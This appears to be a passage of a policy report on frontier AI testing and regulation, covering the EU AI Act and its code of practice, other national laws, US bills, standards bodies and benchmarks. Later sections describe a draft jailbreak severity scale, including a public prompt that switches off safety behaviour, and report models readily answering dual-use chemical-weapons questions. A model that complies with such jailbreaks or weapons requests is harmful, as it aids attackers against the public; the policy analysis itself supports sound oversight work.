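Critics also object to the NSA's double role. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that advises on science policy, argues that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider has the access and expertise to catch a badly designed benchmark. The order's wording is a little less clear-cut, since three agencies develop the benchmark together and the director has to consult other officials. But the director makes the final determination, and no outsider checks it.

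In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already do classified work and have secure buildings and technical staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a particular model is covered. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use.

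NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small electricity company could then check whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could compare itself with the criteria. The government would not have to name the organisations it had chosen.

Liu's proposal would make the benchmark more credible and add only a modest delay. But the research centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because they depend on federal contracts and already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Their assessments would also cover only the classified threshold. The Commerce Department could still send a developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, even if the assessors had found that the developer's model fell below that threshold.

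## Legal duties worked out with industry

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no published standard to check the model against beforehand. A law can set out developers' duties in advance, but parliaments take years to pass laws and methods for testing frontier models change within months. Co-regulation is meant to solve this problem by setting a duty in law and having industry help write the detailed rules for meeting it.

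Under self-regulation, for example, a company promises to report accidents and decides what counts as one. If a government writes the rules alone, officials choose the deadline and form for these reports. Under co-regulation, legislators can require reports "without undue delay" and leave experts, companies and officials to work out how many days that means. The European Union took this approach in its AI Act.

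### Which models the AI Act covers

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have to evaluate a model and report incidents only if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can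 argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on its safeguards, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its infrastructure from hackers. They do not need a licence or any other approval before a release.

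### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act uses a code of practice to settle details that Article 55 does not specify, such as how many days an evaluation should take and who should run it. The AI Office started work on the code in 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs, and more than 1,000 organisations and individuals took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late, and the Commission and member states then accepted it as an adequate way to comply with the Act.

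The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. It takes a developer through these steps:

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and at what point a risk becomes unacceptable, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. For each model, it looks for risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.
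3. It evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Independent external evaluators also test the model, with some exceptions.
4. It compares the results with its own criteria and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, with the evaluation results and the reasons for its decision.
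6. It keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

The reporting deadline depends on the harm. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The fourth step resembles the Seoul commitments, because the company still sets the level of risk it will accept. But the AI Office receives the reasoning behind the decision, and a regulator with legal powers can challenge it. In the third step, a developer can skip external evaluators if it shows that the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A company that releases a series of similar models might therefore rarely need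 external evaluators.

### What signing gains a company

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, although European businesses can download their models.

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to prove compliance, but does not exempt it from the law. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, because the AI Office would mainly check whether they were following the code. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must explain how else it meets the same duties and can expect more questions.

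### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acts through its AI Office, whose powers 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists by article:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
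- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself and require the access it needs to do so.
- Under Article 93, it can require a company to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine the company.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before their release. UK AISI and the American institute have no comparable right.

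The AI Office may not have enough staff to use this right often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Article 92 lets the Office appoint independent experts to help, but someone still has to choose the tests and defend the results against a company's lawyers.

The Hugging Face break-in showed how dependent the office still was on companies. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. By then, OpenAI had been required to report serious incidents for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet punish a failure to report. Because the models were in an internal test, lawyers could also dispute how far the Act applies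 before a model goes on the market.

The office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

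In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

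The public evidence shows only that the AI Office has asked companies questions they must answer. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to withdraw a frontier model by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator, however, and the requests may be the first stage of longer cases.

The EU's simplification package, known as the AI Omnibus, keeps the core duties on frontier developers, including testing of the most powerful models. Companies had lobbied for relief, and the package provides it mainly by delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 when the AI is part of a product that is already regulated, such as a medical device. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual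 images of people without their consent.

### Did developers weaken the code?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. Developers could discuss the text with the chairs in dedicated workshops, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The US government sent the Commission its objections to the draft that month.

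Some changes to the text fit this account. An early draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of a powerful model had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed the law after legislators had agreed on it. The exceptions to external evaluation also suit developers.

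However, the timing of a change does not prove who caused it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants. The chairs could have moved discrimination for that reason alone. They also had good reason to meet developers more often, because few others knew how long an evaluation takes or what access it needs. One chair, Yoshua Bengio, has long called for stronger safety rules. No public record appears to match each company's comments to the changes in the text, and without one outsiders can't measure the companies' influence.

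The evidence supports the complaint about unequal access better than the claim that developers got the code they wanted. The final text keeps external evaluators, a duty not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, and a requirement that every developer assess the risk of loss of control. Some companies disliked it enough to refuse all or part of it.

Companies made the opposite complaint, that the code demands more than the Act does. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that it created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI called the copyright chapter an overreach. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, objected to the third draft's provisions on external risk assessments.

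The companies have a point about external testing. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not require an outsider to do it, and the Act's introductory text mentions internal or independent external testing as alternatives. The Commission replies that nobody has to sign the code, but that reply is weaker in practice than in law. Mätzler describes the office as expecting developers either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way, so the code seems to be the standard even for companies that rejected it. Still, any regulator applying a phrase such as "state of the art" needs some standard, and Meta had the chance to comment on this one.

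### Other laws on testing

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law on a smaller scale. Developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the European threshold, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to accidents. They report the results to the science ministry, which wrote the detailed rules after consulting companies. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, so the law depends more on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

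Japan's parliament went further towards cooperation in its 2025 law on AI research and use. It asked companies to try to cooperate with government policy, and it included no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. Officials can still apply older laws, such as those on privacy or copyright, but they can't use the AI law to make a developer submit a model for testing.

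In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the filing works as an approval, because regulators can reject it and run their own tests. The company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

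Chinese companies take part in the standards committee that wrote these tests, so the system is partly co-regulatory, though the state decides what counts as acceptable. The tests focus on content, including challenges to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can use a powerful model internally without filing.

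California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. That bill would have required outside audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's paper on the successor bill. The successor became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drops all three provisions. Under the Act, large developers must follow the safety framework they publish, and disclose how they assessed a new model for catastrophic risk and whether outsiders took part. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

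California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul commitments had no such penalty. But like the rules against deceiving consumers, the law gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

| Law | Threshold or scope | Who tests | Approval before release | Maximum penalty |
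|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | Developer, often with outsiders under the code; the AI Office can also test | No | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ calculations | Developer | No | 30 million won |
| Japan, 2025 AI law | AI in general | No testing duty | No | None |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Company, then regulators | Yes, in practice | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
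| California, frontier AI law | 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | No | $1 million per violation |

### Bills for compulsory review in the United States

Congress has considered compulsory testing since at least 2024, when five senators from both parties proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan introduce legislation to mitigate extreme AI risks*, Sen. Hassan's office compares the proposed evaluations to the government's screening of foreign investments for security risks. The bill did not become law.

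Two proposals from July 2026 were less demanding. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that the government could not block the model or require a fix. A developer that refused access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

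A document from Sen. Warner's office (2026) that appears to be the bill's text defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, which would include near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident generally requires that harm has occurred, so European officials may hear less about near misses.

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which relied on independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that rise with the size of the developer. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would report on it, and those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion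 in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly audit. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, sets catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, the same figures used in California's law.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger bill that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own separate bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The wider talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

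That same day, while technology executives met Trump at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

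Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with differing state laws, and he warned against legislating in haste. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies preparing for enormous stock market launches would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

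Cruz's objection stopped the bill without a vote, so it does not show how many senators opposed mandatory review. In a newspaper article published that day, Hawley backed mandatory testing before release, and Cruz was working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks. Cruz's worry about concentrated authority is reasonable after the Fable 5 case, but officials already have that authority, with fewer limits than Warner's bill would have set.

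Members of Congress had made stronger proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
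| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would replace the informal American system with an open licence. The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching, because its evaluators would also test models that a company uses only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

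In December, only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and just one of them was a Republican. Obernolte had not joined the revised version of the bill he once led. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Uuk, but Trump can veto what they pass. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

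## Shared standards and test methods

Whichever AI safety bill Congress passes, if any, testers will still need agreed ways to measure a model. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that standards can turn regulation into practical guidance for companies and give evaluations a comparable baseline. But people use the word "standard" for four different things:

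- A measurement method is a way of designing and running a test so that other people can repeat it and compare results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft of this kind, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which takes an organisation through four stages to build an assessment of its own AI systems.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.
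- A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, under which a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, keeps records and reviews its own work.
- A legal threshold is a number or condition in law that triggers a duty or a penalty, such as the 10²⁵ training calculations in the EU's AI Act.

Customers can misjudge a model's safety if they confuse management standards with model tests. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without testing whether any of its models are dangerous, so a hospital that sees the certificate learns about the company's documentation and practices but very little about what the model can do.

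### From a score to a pass or fail

WMDP-Chemistry is a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make chemical weapons. Human experts score 43.3 per cent on it. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), all the frontier models in its comparison scored significantly higher.

An official still can't tell from those scores alone whether to allow a model. If the rule is that no model may beat the experts, all of those models fail. If the limit is 80 per cent, a model that scores 70 passes, even though it fails under the first rule. Another official might set no limit on the score, because answering exam questions is much easier than guiding a person through a laboratory procedure. Knowledge of chemistry isn't enough to choose between these options, because each depends on a judgement about how much risk to accept.

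CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome and the threshold they are testing for. China's rules on generative AI include public pass marks, but the hacking threshold under the American executive order is classified.

### The American consortium

NIST, the American standards agency, set up its AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. MeriTalk lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members, along with non-profits and state and local governments. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, products, data or models.

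In May 2026 the agency renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and shifted its emphasis to measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. NIST has given the work to six task groups:

1. One writes "zero drafts" of standards for testing AI systems.
2. One develops tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
3. One looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
4. One works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on faults such as leaked information and flawed reasoning in language models.
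5. One designs templates for documenting data, models and tests.
6. One shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

A zero draft is a preliminary text, made as thorough as possible, that NIST gives to the private bodies that write formal standards. Government officials and companies therefore work together on the first version before industry leads the process that produces the final standard. Only the chemical and biological group deals mainly with the weapons risks that governments look for in frontier models, and NIST had to restart that group.

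The consortium is only just restarting. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from late July, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. According to the same page, members may describe the consortium in public only with one approved passage, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products under the scheme. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance. These rules stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, but they also make it harder for members to complain openly that a draft standard is too weak.

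### Standards for agents

CAISI opened a separate effort on AI agents in early 2026. It asked for comments on how to secure them and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST also sought comments on a paper about agents' identity, because a bank, for example, needs to be able to tell whose instructions an agent is carrying out.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a modest role for the government. NIST brings experts together, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while industry leads on the standards. The stated aims include secure agents and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

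Pillsbury advised its clients that companies that engaged early might shape the standards before they influenced procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. This is good advice, and it shows how a voluntary standard can gain force without a new law. Once a federal agency writes the standard into a contract, the supplier has to meet it. The companies that could spare staff for the meetings will have had the most say in its wording.

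### Free testing software in Britain and Singapore

UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. An Inspect test has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model works on them (for instance, whether it can run programs), and a scorer that marks the result. Because the parts are separate, a tester can change the tools the model gets while keeping the same tasks and scorer. People outside government also use Inspect, including METR, a non-profit evaluator that has moved its own tests to it.

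Sharing software removes one source of disagreement between testers, but their results can still differ if they use different settings. In the international network's third joint exercise, changing a single setting sharply lowered one model's average score. Testers therefore also have to publish their settings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly recommends that reports disclose the system tested, the tools and software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These recommendations are sensible, and outsiders could use them to assess OpenAI's own reports.

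Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop open testing tools with industry, and Google, IBM and Microsoft were among its first leading members. Its Project Moonshot software tests language models and the products built on them. In February 2025 the foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator started a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

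Singapore's pilot covered finished products, such as tools for hospitals and banks, rather than frontier models before release. Participants found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular product. They had to examine the steps inside a product as well as its final answer, because a correct answer can come from a faulty process. The organisers followed the pilot with a permanent testing sandbox in July 2025. Britain and Singapore have both released free testing tools, but Singapore has done more to create a market of private testers.

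### Late standards in Europe

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025. The national standards organisations that make up these bodies send experts, many of them from companies, to a joint committee. If the Commission has formally listed one of these standards, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the law.

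The two bodies missed the deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month, they also agreed to shorten the process by letting a draft skip its final vote if it did well in the previous one. They aimed to have the main standards ready by late 2026. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for delaying the rules on high-risk systems.

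Frontier developers follow the code of practice instead of these standards. The code took only about a year to write. CEN and CENELEC were slower partly because their process seeks agreement among many countries and interests. This gives a small company in Portugal, for example, at least a formal route into the discussion through its national standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that more than half of the joint committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

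### DualChem, a benchmark made with a company

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the American institute, now called CAISSI. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how they divided the work. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale knew how to build a test, and the government knew more about the risks and could bring experts together.

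Older chemistry benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 questions whose purpose is ambiguous, on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. For example, a procedure for making a useful protein may also work for a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale has withheld the data so that developers can't train their models on it.

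Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how serious a dual-use question was differed considerably from the experts'. The models usually answered a question even when they identified that it might be dual-use.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, found this gap the most surprising result. She had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but they did not follow that pattern. Some earlier models were even less careful. The 2025 comparison that used WMDP-Chemistry also included another test, on which the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.3 per cent of explicitly dangerous chemical questions.

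The refusal result is probably more useful to a government than the 67 per cent figure, because it shows a fault in the model's behaviour that a developer can work on directly. Scale wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but accuracy on questions is only indirect evidence of that. Direct evidence would require a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't, as UK AISI did with virus recovery.

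Scale set no pass mark. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said the company could "easily" build such tests in any field the government cared about. Scale sells testing and would profit from that work. Its customers have included developers of frontier models, and Meta, which builds its own, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025. CAISSI therefore has good reason to have people without such ties check the questions and repeat some of the scoring, although none of this shows that DualChem favours anyone.

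### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The Fable 5 dispute in June 2026 was about how serious one jailbreak was. The Commerce Department treated it as grounds for an export order, while Anthropic called it narrow. Two weeks later, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the jailbreak's exact severity was still contested. The two sides had no common scale for comparing their judgements.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. Amazon's researchers had reported the jailbreak that started the dispute. The draft covers only hacking and scores a jailbreak on four questions:

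| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work on? | One technique that works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | The model does most of the work |
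| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find it? | The technique is already public |

The tester adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. In two of the examples, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is a CJS-4, and one that produces a harmless textbook attack is a CJS-0.

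Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same output would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

That is a reasonable way to measure added risk, but it also suits developers. Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could write the same attack code, and that argument would move the finding towards the bottom of this scale. The baseline also rises as companies release stronger models. If several developers release models with a dangerous skill, a jailbreak that unlocks that skill in the next model scores lower, even though the public is no safer. Officials would need a second measure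 to assess the total danger as well as what one more model adds.

The draft does not appear to specify who decides when a developer and an outside tester disagree. Such disagreements are common, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He reports that developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables for fixes. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least identify which of the four scores they disagree about.

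### Should industry help write the tests?

One reason to involve developers is that they know how their models use tools, which prompts bring out the best performance and which tests the models have already mastered. A government that wrote its tests alone might well include questions that every model can answer, or use a model so poorly that it looks harmless. CAISSI also can't afford to build hundreds of good benchmarks without help.

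The case against letting companies help choose the tests is that they have an interest in tests they can pass. Without cheating, a company can suggest subjects in which its models do well and object to the others as immature. The choice of tests can matter a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much closer to the best American models on the benchmarks its developer chose than on CAISI's list. Those benchmarks measured ability, where a company wants a high score, but on tests for danger it wants a low score, which is easier to get, whether by accident or on purpose.

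Shared projects can have this problem even when no single company controls them. The Linux Foundation set up the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Its members write the specifications, according to the certification company Nemko Digital, which lists 13 founding members. They include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products assessors would examine, and firms that would sell the assessments. The list has no governments or campaign groups, but it does include buyers such as Mastercard and Siemens, which have their own reasons to want demanding tests, at least for faults that would cost them money.

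The argument became urgent in July 2026, when American officials considered a frontier AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Lawfare traces the idea from an April proposal to a plan under review at the White House. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants such a body to consult the leading developers on its first tests and later to write secret ones without them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The idea of a self-regulatory body was still under discussion in October, when *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence might let industry leaders set one up for safety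 and security standards.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, contains the most developed objection. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts of interest by having more public governors than industry governors, but the public governors can acquire conflicts too.

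Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work into three parts. Money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group, would carry out the evaluations. The advocacy group ARI takes a similar view on who should define safety. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set the standards after considering industry practice, because companies should not "define safety on their own terms".

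The division is attractive but less clear-cut than it looks, because the testing software can change the score. If developers paid for software that gave agents poor tools or too little time, their models would appear less dangerous even under the strictest specification. Evaluators would need to be able to examine and alter the software, as they can with Inspect.

Secret questions help with a different part of the problem, because a developer can't object to questions it has never seen. NIST began a programme that uses them, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral host and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results for one model (NIST, 2026). These first tests cover quantum devices, genomics and events in videos, according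 to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. The programme does not yet test for danger, though the same arrangement could be used to do so.

Secret test questions are harder for outsiders to check, but a testing institute can help by publishing a few samples, showing the rest to independent experts in confidence, and releasing old questions when it replaces them. It should also choose its tests before it sees any results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

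Third-party evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the government, can also supply tests that no developer has chosen. But they usually get access one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

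The evidence favours letting developers propose tasks, explain their models and point out errors, while people without a stake in the score choose the final tests and set the threshold. The DualChem partnership came fairly close to this, since the government picked the subject and kept the policy decision. It has not yet announced what score, if any, would count as too dangerous.

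## Does government testing help or hinder innovation?

National AI plans promise both growth and safety tests, but people disagree about whether the two are compatible. Some argue that testing slows innovation because reviews delay new models, which costs developers money and helps their rivals, and that the added safety does not justify these losses. Others argue that distrust keeps people from using AI, that independent tests would reassure them, and that one trusted test could replace many. Critics of the plans worry instead that a government eager for growth will tell its testers to promote the AI industry, and that the testers will examine fewer dangers as a result.

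Before the White House wrote the 2025 plan, Anthropic asked for more federal capacity to test models for national security risks, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. That relief would save OpenAI the cost of following many sets of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's later proposal for a federal law gave far more detail on how to override state laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. More than 90 civil society groups answered the White House plan with a "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that industry lobbyists should not write the rules for AI.

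### How long do reviews delay a release?

Ordinary testing under access agreements has caused little visible delay. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025 while British testers were still attacking their safeguards. The clear delays came in June 2026 and followed government restrictions rather than scheduled tests. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after it reached the first approved partners.

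The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 could make delays routine. Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day limit, according to BGR Group, a lobbying firm.

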